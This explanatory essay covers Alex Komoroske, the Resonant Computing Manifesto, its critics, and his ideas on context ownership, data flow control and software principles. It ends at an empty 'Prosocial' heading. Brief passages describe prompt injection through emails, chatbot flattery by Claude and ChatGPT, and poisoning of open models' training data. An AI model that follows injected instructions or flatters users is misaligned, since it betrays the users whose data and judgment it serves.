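# Alex Komoroske and the Resonant Computing Manifesto

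## How the manifesto came about and what it argues

*The Resonant Computing Manifesto* (2025), by Maggie Appleton, Samuel Arbesman, Daniel Barcay and colleagues, is a short public statement about how people should build software now that artificial intelligence (AI) can tailor it to each person. The entrepreneur Alex Komoroske brought together the group of technologists who drafted it. They think that most consumer software leaves people worse off than it should, and that AI could deepen the problem or help solve it. They call the quality they want from software *resonance*. The AI they have in mind is the large language model (LLM), which has learned from large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language and can also write computer programs.

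Komoroske worked at Google for thirteen years, according to Garfield in the podcast interview *AI Doesn't Have To Be This Way feat. Alex Komoroske*. He was a director of product management, responsible at different times for Chrome's web platform (the part of the browser that runs websites), Search and augmented reality. He then ran corporate strategy at the payments company Stripe, and left to start a company, Common Tools, with Bernhard Seefeld, another of the manifesto's drafters.

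### From a group chat to a launch

In Galaxy Brain's *Grok’s "Digital Undressing" Crisis and a Manifesto to Build a Better Internet* (2026), Komoroske, investor Zoe Weinberg and Michael Masnick, who runs the technology-policy site Techdirt, told Atlantic journalist Charlie Warzel how the group began. Komoroske had noticed that he was having the same conversation with several people separately, so he put them all into a Signal group chat and held a video call every couple of weeks for almost a year. The early calls had no agenda, and by one drafter's account, nobody had joined to write a manifesto. That drafter remembered wanting to end the calls by asking what the group was going to produce, and credited Komoroske with keeping everyone away from action items for long enough.

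Steven Levy gives a more political account in a WIRED profile, "It's Time to Save Silicon Valley From Itself". By 2025, Levy writes, the group thought that Big Tech had strayed far from its early ideals. As Silicon Valley drew closer to political interests, someone made "a casual suggestion" that they set out a different course, and a few of them began drafting. The programmer Simon Willison, who helped draft the manifesto, quotes this passage in his blog post *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* (Willison, 2025).

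They knew that the industry already had plenty of manifestos. One of the three on Galaxy Brain had published a rebuttal of investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* but did not think of the new text as a reply to it. Another thought that debate in Silicon Valley had split between people who want to accelerate technology and people preoccupied with catastrophe, and hoped to reach people in neither camp. The group aimed for a modest tone, and the text includes an admission that its signatories do not have all the answers.

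Komoroske emailed the first version to his mailing list on 22 October 2025 as *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* (Komoroske, 2025). The email included the full text and the names of fourteen drafters and thirty-five supporters, and invited readers to sign. The group kept revising until 18 November, the date on the current version. They reworded some of the principles, added a few opening lines about beautiful buildings and courtyards, and replaced "users" with "us" in a reference to keeping people glued to screens. They also removed "scalable" from a promise to build "scalable resonant ecosystems", where it fit poorly with the manifesto's argument against scale.

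The manifesto launched publicly on 4 December 2025, at WIRED's Big Interview event in San Francisco. Masnick wrote about it the next day in Techdirt's *Bring Back Innovation That Empowers, Rather Than Extracts*. Willison, also writing on 5 December, dates the launch to that day, but Masnick was on the stage and dates it to the previous afternoon. Komoroske also announced on 5 December, in *komoroske-updates*, the archive of his mailing list, that the manifesto was "now officially launched". The current version lists a fifteenth contributor, the internet writer Clay Shirky. His name is missing from both the October email and the credits in Masnick's post, so it must have been added after the launch.

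Neither Komoroske nor Masnick expected much from the document alone. Komoroske told Levy he was "under no illusion" that a manifesto would fix the industry. Masnick hoped employees could use it to push back against some of the incentives at their companies.

### Resonance and the quality without a name

The Resonant Computing Manifesto takes its central idea from the architect Christopher Alexander, who spent his career asking why some buildings deaden the people in them and others make people feel more alive. Alexander wrote of a "quality without a name", which people recognize by intuition when a place is in tune with life. He thought builders who learned to recognize it could produce it reliably. The manifesto calls this quality resonance and extends it to software. Something resonant appeals to a person's deeper values, and the more they engage with it, the more nourished they feel.

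Komoroske calls the opposite of resonant *hollow*, meaning that something attracts people in the moment and leaves them with regret. He stressed on Galaxy Brain that hollow and resonant things look much alike during use, and that the difference shows only afterwards. His test is to wait a day or a week and then ask whether you would proudly recommend the thing to somebody you care about. Someone at Meta once told him that the company's numbers clearly showed people love doomscrolling, but Komoroske did not think that was love. Another drafter distinguished what people want from what they want to want. If they are right, a company cannot tell hollow products from resonant ones by counting clicks or minutes, because those are measured during use and the regret comes later.

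The group had the word "resonance" before it brought in architecture. One drafter, an admirer of Alexander who had lived a few blocks from him, doubted that Alexander ever used the word for the quality, and recalled that he had tried terms like "wholeness" and "aliveness". An early reader could not see why a text about technology had suddenly turned to buildings, so the group added the lines about courtyards to introduce the subject.

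Levy reports that the group chose "resonant" because they liked its positive connotations. When a Techdirt reader commented that the word sounded like pseudoscience and that "principled computing" would be better, Masnick replied that the group had considered around a hundred names. They had tried several in conversation, and all of them felt awkward until "resonant". "Principled" would have suggested a kind of morality, while the group wanted to name a goal for what tools should do. On Galaxy Brain, the drafters had a similar worry about "responsible tech", a phrase that too many other movements already used.

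### The argument and its critics

Three days after the launch, the blogger wesleyac (2025) went through the whole manifesto passage by passage in *The “Resonant Computing Manifesto” is not very good* and disputed nearly every step. In the Techdirt comments, Masnick replied to his own readers, who had some of the same complaints.

The Resonant Computing Manifesto argues that feeds capture attention and leave people anxious and isolated, and that platforms that now stand between people and their work, food or dating make all of these feel colder. It says the people who build these products "aren't bad or evil" and that most of them entered the industry hoping to improve the world. It attributes the problem to incentives and habits that have formed around *hyper-scale*, which means building one product for as many people as possible and judging it by growth.

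Komoroske explained the mechanism on Galaxy Brain. Suppose five companies each run an enormous consumer product and want more of people's time. People have only so many waking minutes in a day, so at some point each company can gain minutes only by taking them from the others. It does that by making its product a little more engaging than theirs, whether or not people are glad of it later. Nobody has to intend any harm. For example, one of the drafters said that Facebook's builders wanted to connect the world, and that the damage came from how millions of people and their incentives interacted. On another podcast, Revolution.Social, Komoroske described technologists in a "zombie state", obeying an instruction to "make number go up".

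The diagnosis seems right to wesleyac, who disputes the cause. wesleyac argues that economic forces were already atomizing and alienating people through bureaucracy before anyone had a computer, and that digital technology only sped this up. The post cites David Graeber's book on bureaucracy, *The Utopia of Rules*, for the history. The correction is fair, but much of the premise still holds. A person who feels processed by an office has a different complaint from one who has lost an evening to a feed, and competition for people's waking minutes is enough to explain the second complaint. The correction does imply a limit on how much alienation better software could cure.

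A related objection is that the drafters misidentify the causes. wesleyac argues that interest rates and taxes shape firms far more than "business and cultural assumptions" do. A listener who commented on Techdirt's podcast episode about the manifesto blamed the economic system and the law, and thought that breaking up the big companies would achieve more than any principle for software. The drafters who spoke on Galaxy Brain largely accepted that capitalism and politics were among the causes. They answered that other people had already written plenty about those causes, and that some of the harm comes from ordinary product managers who raise a metric without considering the consequences. Komoroske added that he and others were also working on structural changes to how software reaches people. The point about product managers seems true but weak. If hyper-scale is profitable because of how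 investors and regulators behave, a manager who asks whether a product is resonant may lose to a competitor who doesn't.

The line about good people drew the most anger. wesleyac points out that everyone has known for more than twenty years that software engineering pays well, and says money and class seem likelier motives for most of the industry than a wish to improve the world. gameboat wrote an anonymous and openly hostile post, *the resonant computing manifesto*, which counts at least three long-serving former Google employees and three venture capitalists among the drafters. gameboat reads the line as wealthy insiders excusing themselves and their colleagues.

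Masnick defended the same line on Techdirt, where a reader had answered it with a list of billionaires. He replied that the passage was about the engineers and product managers who build the products, many of whom want to make something good, and not about billionaires. He admitted that some people had refused to sign because they found the text too soft, but said the group wanted a bottom-up movement that would give workers the means to resist their bosses. He argued that workers who don't see themselves as villains would stop listening to anyone who called them that.

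This is a good reason to write the sentence, but it isn't evidence that the sentence is true. The point about pay fits well with the rest of the drafters' account, since people who join the industry for the money are responding to incentives, but it weakens the strategy. Levy imagined idealists who would give up a chance at a vice-presidency to make software they would want to use themselves. If wesleyac is right about why people join the industry, there will not be many of them.

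The second premise is that, for decades, anyone who wanted software to reach many people had to design it for a typical user and leave out the unusual cases. A program costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so a company recovers its costs by selling the same thing to everybody. The drafters think this is largely why the digital world has come to resemble the lifeless buildings that Alexander disliked.

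Here wesleyac again blames bureaucracy and asks what is so bad about standards, since standard metric sizes for machine screws seem a worthwhile trade. Wesleyac also doesn't remember Alexander opposing standardization. Alexander's book *A Pattern Language* gives people shared concepts for discussing and building places that suit them, and hypertext can do the same for online communities.

I think this is the most interesting objection in the post because it uses the drafters' own authority, Alexander, against them. Distinguishing standard parts from identical results answers most of it. Alexander standardized the vocabulary so that the buildings could differ. The drafters dislike identical results, but they need standard parts as much as anybody, since programs from different makers cannot work together without shared formats.

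The distinction makes the premise look too strong, though. If standard tools can give varied results, then software never strictly had to fit the average user. Komoroske's own examples support this. When Warzel asked him for existing software that feels home-grown, he named the spreadsheet and HyperCard, an early program for making stacks of linked cards, which the makers of the game *Myst* used to build its original version. Both gave everybody the same product but let people make things that the designers had not foreseen, and both are decades older than LLMs. gameboat adds that a programmer can still find out what a person needs and write a clear, simple program for it by hand, but that there is no money in it. So the obstacles were cost and skill. HyperCard took some learning, Komoroske himself called spreadsheets intimidating, and bespoke work takes a programmer's time for every customer.

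The third premise is that AI removes this obstacle. *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* says software can now "respond fluidly to the context and particularity of each human", and can do it for everyone at once. *Context* here means the stored information about a person that an AI system draws on. On Galaxy Brain, Komoroske compared today's software to a big-box store that offers three beige boxes, all of them bad. He said that because an LLM can write small programs on demand, software could become more like something that grows in a person's own garden. He had made several such tools for himself. Only technical people could do this at the time, but he expected almost everyone to be able to before long. Weinberg conceded that the passage in the manifesto was a little ahead of its time.

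In a post, wesleyac asks for a single example and argues that useful software has to be robust and understandable as well as flexible. According to the post, LLMs are very bad at handling errors and writing documentation, so a sound program adapted to an unusual purpose is better than a fragile one that fits perfectly. Models have become much better at programming since December 2025, so the complaint about quality is outdated. The complaint about understanding has held up better, because a program that no human wrote and only one person uses has no other users who might find its faults or explain how it works.

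If AI is going to free people from software that shapes them against their will, wesleyac also asks, why do companies keep adding LLMs to products whose users never wanted them? Masnick addressed a related objection when a Techdirt reader found the text too enthusiastic about AI. He replied that the group has in mind personal AI that big companies do not control, because it would let people take more control themselves, and that the technology could stay useful even if the investment bubble burst. The drafters could add that unwanted AI features are an expected result of hyper-scale. Still, wesleyac's objection shows that the ability to tailor software does not put the user in charge of the tailoring. Masnick's answer works only if people can get AI that they control.

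The drafters then assert that on any path "the future of computing will be hyper-personalized". They do not argue for this, and wesleyac asks what it means and why it should be inevitable, given that talking to an LLM seems no more personalized than scrolling through a social media feed. The comparison partly supports the drafters, because if feeds count as personalized, the commercial path has led in that direction for years. But that trend does not rule out wesleyac's preferred option of leaving LLMs out of most software. Plenty of good tools work the same way for everyone, and people can come to rely on a tool because it behaves consistently.

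Feeds, the drafters' main example of harm, fit each person very closely, which seems to conflict with the complaint that software fits nobody in particular. Warzel raised a similar doubt, telling his guests that, in his experience, personalization mixed with optimization was often part of the problem. Masnick replied that personalization so far had mostly meant optimizing for the company. Komoroske said it depends on whether the tool is meant to work its way into "the crevices of your brain" to sell advertising or to extend the person's own intentions. Their answers suggest that the two complaints are compatible, because a company shows each person different content but chooses one goal and optimizes everyone's feed for it.

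The Resonant Computing Manifesto concludes that what matters is whether personalization keeps people passively at their screens or helps them give their attention to what they care about. This conclusion needs less support than the manifesto gives it, because it applies to whatever personalized software exists, even if such software is not inevitable and even if alienation is older than the computer. To make personalization serve the person using it, the manifesto proposes, as a starting point, that software should be private, dedicated, plural, adaptable and prosocial.

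## Komoroske's notes on context, centralization and intention

Komoroske spent much of 2025 thinking about how people could get AI that they control. He records his thinking in *Bits and Bobs*, weekly notes that he keeps in an open Google document and emails to subscribers. Entries range from a single sentence to a long list of short bullet points. He repeats ideas from week to week with small changes, so it is fairly easy to tell which ones he had before the manifesto and which he added afterwards.

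Komoroske's *Bits and Bobs 2/3/25* (2025) already includes the topics "Aggregators as overlords" and "Software that works for you". An *aggregator* is a company that gathers most users in one place, so suppliers must accept its terms to reach them. Six weeks later, in *Bits and Bobs 3/17/25* (Komoroske, 2025), he complained that apps are "a jail for your data". He contrasted them with older desktop applications, which keep their files on the computer's disk, where other programs can open them. An app keeps its data inside itself, which makes it safe to install but forces people to work wherever their data already is. He doubted that AI would fix this by itself, because someone who could generate apps on demand would still end up with separate apps, each holding its own data.

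The March notes also cover the economic part of the argument. Komoroske borrows Clay Shirky's term "Coasian floor" for the smallest project a company finds worth undertaking. Because software costs a lot to write, the floor is high, and companies ignore needs that only a few people share.

The topics of Komoroske's *Bits and Bobs 4/28/25* (2025) included "Scale-independent resonance" and "Private Intelligence". He was using the manifesto's central word almost six months before he emailed the manifesto to the same mailing list.

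### Who holds the context

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay predicting a "gentle singularity", in which AI gradually makes society richer. Komoroske's reply, *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, appeared in Techdirt on 16 June. He shared Altman's hopes for the technology but thought Altman had left out who would distribute and control it. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to become a "super-assistant" through which most people would encounter AI. Komoroske compared such an assistant to a benevolent dictator. He argued that people would have no way to correct its mistakes and no alternative to it, however good its intentions.

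His main worry was people's context. ChatGPT had begun to store information about its users, who could not fully inspect it. Komoroske called this a dossier, something that is about you and not for you. He expected a familiar sequence in which a company adds memory and personalization, then steers people toward sponsored content, and finally nudges them toward whatever benefits the platform. He did not accuse OpenAI's staff of bad intentions, and he conceded that the models might have to be centralized because they cost so much to build. He saw the danger in one company both supplying the model and storing the context. In a Bluesky post that day, which BMann Consulting's *Article* quotes, he wrote that whether AI becomes universal infrastructure, like electricity, or another set of aggregators, like social media, "depends on who owns your context".

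A Techdirt reader called Jonathan objected that central control was OpenAI's business strategy, hardly a "blind spot". He argued that investors fund these companies because they expect somebody to win that control, so Komoroske's warning and Altman's promises both encourage them. Jonathan is probably right about the motive. If so, an essay will not change OpenAI's strategy, and Komoroske has to hope that people will prefer some other product.

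In *Bits and Bobs 1/19/26* (Komoroske, 2026), he noted that OpenAI had announced advertising in ChatGPT, a step he had forecast not long before. The announcement confirms the incentive he described, but it does not show that OpenAI uses people's memories to manipulate them.

Komoroske explained the technical side of this to Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, on its podcast AI & I. AI and I's *Intentional Tech* (2025) dates the episode to 9 July 2025, after the essay. They mention ChatGPT's period of excessive flattery that spring as recent, so they may have recorded the episode some weeks earlier.

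In Every's *Transcript*, Komoroske divides an AI system into two layers. The bottom layer is a *stateless* model, which keeps nothing after answering a request. The top layer is the context, which changes as the person uses the system. If several companies offer good stateless models, people can switch between them freely, so it matters less who owns any one of them. Who owns the context matters much more, because people would lose it by leaving.

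He had experienced a company mixing everything it knew about him. When he asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, the answer included the starting salary at his company, which came from a conversation about signing bonuses six months earlier. He imagined somebody confiding their insecurities to a chatbot as they would to a therapist, and the chatbot then bringing them up while the person was showing their boss something at work.

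The division is useful, but users still have to trust the model's provider. A stateless model has to read whatever context comes with each request, and the company running it could keep a copy. A user who switches models also still has to contend with the new model's biases. Komoroske acknowledged the problem of bias and said he was more interested in the upper layer.

### What people want to want

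Shipper and Komoroske also discussed *intentional technology*, Komoroske's name at the time for technology that helps people do what they mean to do rather than showing them what catches their eye. Social media companies infer what people want from what they click on, which would suggest that people want to look at car crashes. If asked, the same people might say that they intend to spend time with their families or read arguments that challenge them. Komoroske calls these intentions what people "want to want".

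In his best example, he admitted that he liked the chatbot Claude partly because it kept telling him how astute his observations were. He wanted the praise, though he didn't want to want it. A company that counted his return visits would conclude that Claude should flatter him more.

Shipper thought chatbots might avoid what happened to social media. He pointed out that users revolted when ChatGPT became too flattering but never revolted in the same way against Facebook's feed. People may treat a chatbot more like an acquaintance and want its praise to be earned. Komoroske replied that people notice flattery when it is egregious. His fondness for Claude supports his point, since he saw through its compliments and still enjoyed them.

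Shipper also asked which of OpenAI's decisions showed that it was maximizing engagement, given that it sells subscriptions. Komoroske gave few specifics. He called engagement maximization the default path for a technology company and said that in Altman's place he would do much the same. He thinks it is necessary but not sufficient for people to pay for their computing, because a free service serves whoever is paying for it.

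He gave intentional technology four components:

- It is *human-centered*, which means that it serves the person's intentions and not a corporation's.
- It is *private by design*, so only the person can see their data, and they decide who else may.
- It is *prosocial*, helping people take part in society instead of leaving each on "a little island".
- It is *open-ended*, so people can build things with it that its makers did not plan.

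The drafters later turned these into the manifesto's five principles. Komoroske had a mechanism in mind for most of the components. Payment would align the service with the person, encryption would protect the data, and a new security model would let people build. He named none for the prosocial component, and the other mechanisms would not guarantee it, since a person could own all their data, pay for their own computing and still use it to avoid everybody.

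The publisher Tim O'Reilly had planned to open his online conference on 9 September 2025 with remarks on why AI would not end in one dominant platform, but after reading the Techdirt essay he asked Komoroske to open it instead. In the slides for the talk, *Why Centralized AI is Not Our Inevitable Future*, Komoroske puts "Hyper-scale" and "Engagement maxing" next to "Junk Food" and "Regret". He calls an assistant that serves its maker "a double agent". Later slides introduce "Resonant Computing" and list five qualities: dedicated, private, decentralized, adaptable and prosocial. The manifesto keeps four of those words and changes "decentralized" to "plural".

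If Komoroske showed these slides in September, he had almost the whole scheme six weeks before he emailed the manifesto, but the slides are undated and he could have edited them later. At least the food comparison is older than the October text, because his *Bits and Bobs 9/29/25* (2025) includes "Junk food software" among its topics.

### How a browser rule ties data to apps

Komoroske claims that a browser security rule, the *same-origin model*, helped large technology companies hoard data. He told Shipper that the rule arose more or less by accident. Early web servers kept no record of their visitors and gave everybody the same page. When browsers added cookies, small pieces of data that a site stores on a visitor's computer, the easiest choice was to return each cookie only to the site that had set it. Browsers kept the same boundary when web pages later became able to store more data.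 As a result, each *origin*, which is roughly a domain such as google.com, cannot read the data of any other. Phone apps work in much the same way.

The rule makes it safe to click on a link to an unknown site, because the site starts out knowing nothing about the visitor. Once the visitor types something in, however, the site can send that data anywhere, so people have to trust whoever made it. If a startup and Google Calendar both offer a new scheduling feature, most people will choose Google, because it already has their appointments, while the startup would need them all entered again and might mishandle them.

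Every's *He’s Building AI for the Person You Want to Become* calls this tendency "data gravity". Data accumulates where data already is, and as the companies that hold it grow, so does the smallest project they will consider. Komoroske recalled that an idea that might attract 50,000 people had no chance at Google, where colleagues thought in tens of millions of users. Many useful features need data that only a few companies hold, and those companies are too large to pursue most of them.

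He describes the underlying constraint as an "iron triangle". A system can safely combine any two of untrusted code, sensitive data and network access. With all three, a stranger's program could read someone's bank login and send it to a thief. Websites run strangers' code with network access, so they start without the visitor's data. Phone apps can have data and network access, but Apple first reviews the code and decides what people may install.

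LLMs make the problem more urgent because they are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model will read. An email from a stranger can then act like a program, and a model that can access private files and send messages may use those abilities to follow the email's instructions.

Komoroske had sketched his remedy in the March notes. An operating system cannot track what an app does with data internally, so it has to treat anything entering the app as if it could reach every part of it, and it keeps apps apart for that reason. Under Komoroske's proposal, each piece of data would carry rules about where it could go. The runtime, the software that executes other programs, would track the data and block any flow that broke the rules. People could then run a program without trusting whoever wrote it. Komoroske calls this "contextual flow control",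 after Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. In July he told Shipper that the idea was "still very fuzzy".

The proposed remedy is more convincing than the history. According to the podcast's episode description, the same-origin rule is to blame for Facebook, Google and every data monopoly since. Komoroske himself called it only one of the drivers of aggregation, and elsewhere in the interview he gave an explanation of Facebook's rise that doesn't require the rule. Students at other universities wanted to be on the network that Harvard students used, and each group that joined made it more attractive to the next. He also said that many startups begin by asking people to connect their Gmail inbox and that early adopters mostly agree, so the rule evidently does not stop people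 from sharing data when they want to.

The incentives of the companies that hold the data seem at least as important. In *Bits and Bobs 12/8/25* (Komoroske, 2025), he discussed the closure of Crosshatch, a company that had tried to get separate services to share context. He concluded that the companies behind such services want data to come in but not go out, and that it would be easier to build an ecosystem without silos than to change their minds. But people would have to get their existing data out of the silos before they could use the new ecosystem for much. In the same notes he softened his position on the same-origin model, writing that it should stay and "just shouldn't be the only model".

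### A shopping list for one shop

Komoroske's most useful example, written after he had emailed the manifesto, is an imagined shopping list that sorts itself by the aisles of the local supermarket (*Bits and Bobs 11/24/25*; Komoroske, 2025). Almost everybody who buys groceries could use one, but each version helps only the customers of one shop. No software company would make money from it. A supermarket chain could offer one as an extra, but would have no reason to make it work in a competitor's shops.

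Suppose a neighbor has written a small program that sorts shopping lists by aisle. Under the current model, you would have to install the neighbor's app, copy your list into it and hope it did not send the list elsewhere. Under Komoroske's model, the program would come to your list, and the runtime would let it read and reorder the items but not send them out. The runtime would have to be strict, because even a request to download the latest aisle map could leak a little information. If the program worked, other customers of the shop could reuse or adapt it.

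A rule about where data may go cannot guarantee that a program serves the person using it. A sorting program could put a sponsor's biscuits at the top of the list without leaking any data. Controlling the flow of data protects people from theft and surveillance, but they still need a way to find out which programs are good. Komoroske suggests tracking which programs people use more than once. That is a sensible start, but repeat use cannot show whether a program is resonant or hollow.

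Common Tools is meant to build the system where this could happen. It is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Komoroske described its product to Shipper as a "fabric for your digital life", where a person and a private AI work on the same material. Both can add information, connect things or create small pieces of software, whereas a chatbot mostly adds messages to the end of a conversation. The company's name refers to a commons, where any tool someone makes becomes available to everyone else. The security model is supposed to make this sharing safe.

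Komoroske prefers to run all this with *confidential computing*, which uses cloud machines whose memory is encrypted so that even the staff who operate them cannot read it. He does not expect people to use their own machines, because a laptop that is switched off cannot respond to requests from their phone. The cloud hardware also signs a statement identifying the program that is running, so outsiders can check that nobody has altered it. Few users would check, but he thinks they could rely on a knowledgeable friend, who relies on somebody who has audited the code.

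Komoroske was still using the fabric metaphor in 2026. His *Bits and Bobs 2/2/26* (2026) includes "A secure fabric for AI" among its topics, and on 4 November 2026 the publisher O'Reilly released *Resonant Computing and Common Fabric* (2026), a live conversation between Komoroske and Tim O'Reilly. Common Fabric is probably a name for the system that Common Tools set out to build.

Komoroske also used the manifesto's vocabulary in his notes. The topics for 24 November 2025 include "Resonant AI" and "Resonant privacy". Two weeks later he described a resonant privacy model as one that people can use without studying it, and that matches their expectations even better when they look closely.

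### Will models become a commodity?

The plan depends on people being able to change models easily. Komoroske compared model companies to the businesses that laid cables for the early internet, which spent enormous sums and could lose their pricing power when a competitor laid another cable alongside. By November 2025 he considered the models "practically commodity". He expected people to care as little about their model provider as about their electricity provider, though switching models would be easier. A good free model could do to the market what the free operating system Linux had done to expensive versions of Unix.

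He also thought progress might be slowing. Google had just released Gemini 3, which he called the best model available but not transformatively better than the others. He wrote that things would look this way if models were near the top of the s-curve, where rapid improvement levels off. He added that models were already good enough for many tasks, even if they kept improving.

The models were nowhere near their peak. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. It has found that this length doubles within months, and models kept improving quickly through 2026.

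Komoroske's bet on commodity models has held up better than the remark about the curve, though it fails for the most demanding work. Several companies, prominently Chinese ones such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, publish open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The best of these are some months behind the strongest closed models. The length of task that models can handle doubles within months, so even a short lag matters to someone handing over several days of programming, though not to someone sorting a shopping list. Komoroske had allowed for this in November 2025, when he wrote that better models still showed their quality on long tasks but that most uses did not need it.

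The prominence of Chinese developers complicates his comparison of models to electricity. In the same November notes, he worried about most Americans relying on an open Chinese model, because somebody could poison its training data and even a slight bias could have large effects across a society. If that worry is sound, people should care more about where their answers come from than the comparison suggests.

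Model companies can also make their products harder to leave. Komoroske noticed this in March 2025, when OpenAI began offering developers a service that stored the state of their conversations and included built-in tools. He called it a "monkey trap", convenient at first and a problem later. If one model holds a customer's history, an equally good model is not interchangeable with it. Models will therefore not become a commodity just because their quality converges, and customers have a reason to store their context separately.

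Rapid progress in AI models creates a different difficulty for Common Tools. In December 2025 Komoroske estimated that models would have to become a hundred times more capable before ordinary people could get all the software they wanted from a model alone. If people could safely reuse what others had made, he thought, the models were already more than good enough. As models get better at programming, people have less need for the neighbor's aisle sorter, because a model can write a new one. The new program would still need access to the shopping list, so better models weaken the case for sharing strangers' code more than the case for letting people keep their own context.

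## What the five principles require

Common Tools is one company trying to build software that serves the person using it. The five principles have to cover everyone else's software too, so the drafters kept each to a few lines. Four come from the components of intentional technology that Komoroske had listed for Shipper. Private by design became *private*, human-centered became *dedicated*, open-ended became *adaptable*, and *prosocial* kept its name. The fifth principle, *plural*, has no direct counterpart in that list.

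The Resonant Computing Manifesto blames engagement maximization for what went wrong, but none of its five principles directly forbids it. They describe conditions that should make it less likely. A product can meet most of those conditions and still be hollow. For example, someone could build a video feed for themselves, run it at home on private data, and keep tuning it until they can't stop watching. The feed would be private and adaptable, and no company would have a stake in it, but they might still regret the time they spent on it.

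### Private

The first principle requires that people decide how software uses their context. *The Resonant Computing Manifesto*, in the version Komoroske emailed in October 2025, states this absolutely: "Users must stay in full control of their data and context." His earlier component was just as strict, since the encryption keys belonged only to the person.

Six days after the email, on 28 October, the drafters softened the sentence. *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* now calls people "primary stewards of their own context", and the drafters explained in the site's changelog that every system has multiple stakeholders. Under the first version, for example, both correspondents in an email thread would have full control of it, so one could insist on deleting it while the other insisted on keeping it. The word "primary" implies that other people also have a claim, but it doesn't specify whose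 claim takes priority in a dispute.

The manifesto also dropped "data" from its promise of control and kept only "context", which makes the principle easier to satisfy. A bank has to keep records of your payments even if you object, but you could be allowed to correct or delete an assistant's notes on your spending habits. Those notes will also mention other people, and the principle gives no clear say to, for example, a friend whose illness comes up in them.

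wesleyac called this principle "word soup" and asked what it means to control context. The manifesto has no definition. Komoroske's complaints about ChatGPT's memory suggest one: people control their context if they can inspect it, correct it and take it to a competitor.

### Dedicated

Private software lets people decide how their context is used. Dedicated software must serve their interests when it uses that context. The shopping-list program that favors a sponsor's biscuits could be private, but it isn't dedicated. An online adviser could be dedicated but not private if it worked loyally for its clients while keeping files on them that they couldn't see.

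Under the October version, people had to be able to trust that software "holds your best interest as its highest priority". Doctors and lawyers have a similar duty, with the same drawback that somebody has to judge what your best interest is. A recipe app could refuse to show you desserts on the grounds that they are bad for you. The 28 October revision replaced the phrase with a requirement that software "work exclusively for you", with "contextual integrity where data use aligns with your expectations".

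The new wording is less paternalistic, but it is further from Komoroske's idea of what people want to want. When Claude flattered him, it gave him something he enjoyed and had come to expect, so a duty to his best interest would have been a better reason to stop.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity in a 2004 article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, and developed it in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that people object to sharing information only when it breaks the norms of the setting. In the book, she describes those norms by who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, which she calls the *transmission principle*.

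For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. The norms of medicine allow the doctor to consult a specialist about the treatment, but selling the same facts to the patient's employer violates contextual integrity because it changes who receives the information and on what terms. Nissenbaum presumes that a practice is wrong if it breaks an established norm, but its defenders can answer by showing that it serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the norm does.

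The manifesto's gloss usually gives the same result as Nissenbaum's test, because people learn what to expect from norms. The results differ when people have learned to expect bad treatment. Someone who has used free apps for years may fully expect them to sell location data. The sale then matches their expectations, and a company could comply with the principle by announcing its bad practices clearly enough. Nissenbaum would still ask whether the sale suits the setting in which the person shared their location. Conversely, a hospital might search its records to warn patients about a faulty drug. Patients may not have expected the search, but it could pass her test.

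The gloss also mentions only "your" expectations, whereas a norm protects the friend who told you something in confidence. The gloss is broader than Nissenbaum's theory in one respect, because her theory covers information passing between people, and "use" includes what a program does with data that never leaves it, as in the example of the sponsor's biscuits.

wesleyac likes the principle but thinks it is essentially impossible to follow with an LLM. Training a base model costs tens of millions of dollars, by wesleyac's figure, and the few developers who can afford it make political choices about training data and safeguards. A model with safeguards isn't working exclusively for you, so the drafters ought to want them removed.

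Komoroske's split between model and context answers part of this. The software that stores a person's context, chooses what to send to a model and acts on the reply can work for that person alone. If one model refuses a reasonable request, the person can take the same context to another. But this doesn't help if all the good models refuse, and it doesn't help people notice a bias that never shows up as a refusal.

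The drafters could also distinguish safeguards from hidden agendas. A locksmith who won't open your neighbor's door for you is not secretly working against you. This is a good defense of disclosed safeguards, but it doesn't fit the word "exclusively", because the locksmith is also considering the neighbor. "Highest priority" left room for other duties. The drafters made this principle less accommodating to other stakeholders on the same day that they made the private principle more so.

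### Plural and adaptable

The plural principle requires that no single entity control the digital spaces people use, and that people have real alternatives. It complements the privacy principle, because the right to take your context elsewhere is of little use without a good alternative. A monopoly that served everyone loyally would meet the dedicated principle but still fail this one.

Although plural was not among the four components, Komoroske argued for something like it in his Every interview. He called ChatGPT the AOL of this era, after the company that brought many Americans online through a partly closed service. He thinks the open web overtook AOL because the possibilities became too numerous for any one company to explore. He conceded that this might be hopeful, and that open and closed systems tend to alternate. His argument is about which system produces more, but the manifesto's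 principle is about power, so plural would still be worth defending if closed systems turned out to be more inventive.

wesleyac agrees with this principle as well, and thinks that the way companies train LLMs is fundamentally at odds with it. People can at least switch between stateless models or run open-weight ones themselves. Much of the software that the drafters imagine also needs a model only once. After an LLM has written the program that sorts a shopping list, the program can run without it. An assistant that reads your email every morning depends on a model every morning.

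Letting people switch suppliers doesn't distribute power over the models, because a handful of companies would still decide what the leading ones can do and what they cost. Open-weight models don't remove this dependence on a few companies, because their developers also need a lot of money for training and could stop releasing new ones.

*Adaptable* requires that people can make the product they have do something new, not just choose another one. Komoroske had complained that anyone with a niche need has to persuade a product manager to care about it. A social media feed adjusts itself to each person, but it isn't "open-ended", because the person can't turn it into something else. The principle reminded Willison of "malleable software", an idea from the research lab Ink & Switch about tools that people can reshape for themselves.

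wesleyac's preference for modifying a sound program over generating a fragile one is compatible with this principle, because a program that people can modify is adaptable. How much the fragility matters depends on the cost of failure. If the aisle sorter makes a mistake, someone walks back for the milk. If a program that nobody else has tested calculates medicine doses, its only user may be the one who finds the bug.

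A fragile program does less harm when data is kept outside it, because people can discard a bad program and open the same files in another. This doesn't protect them from a program that writes wrong figures into those files without any warning. Relying on software made for one person is therefore reasonable where that person would notice a mistake and could undo it, and much riskier elsewhere.

### Prosocial

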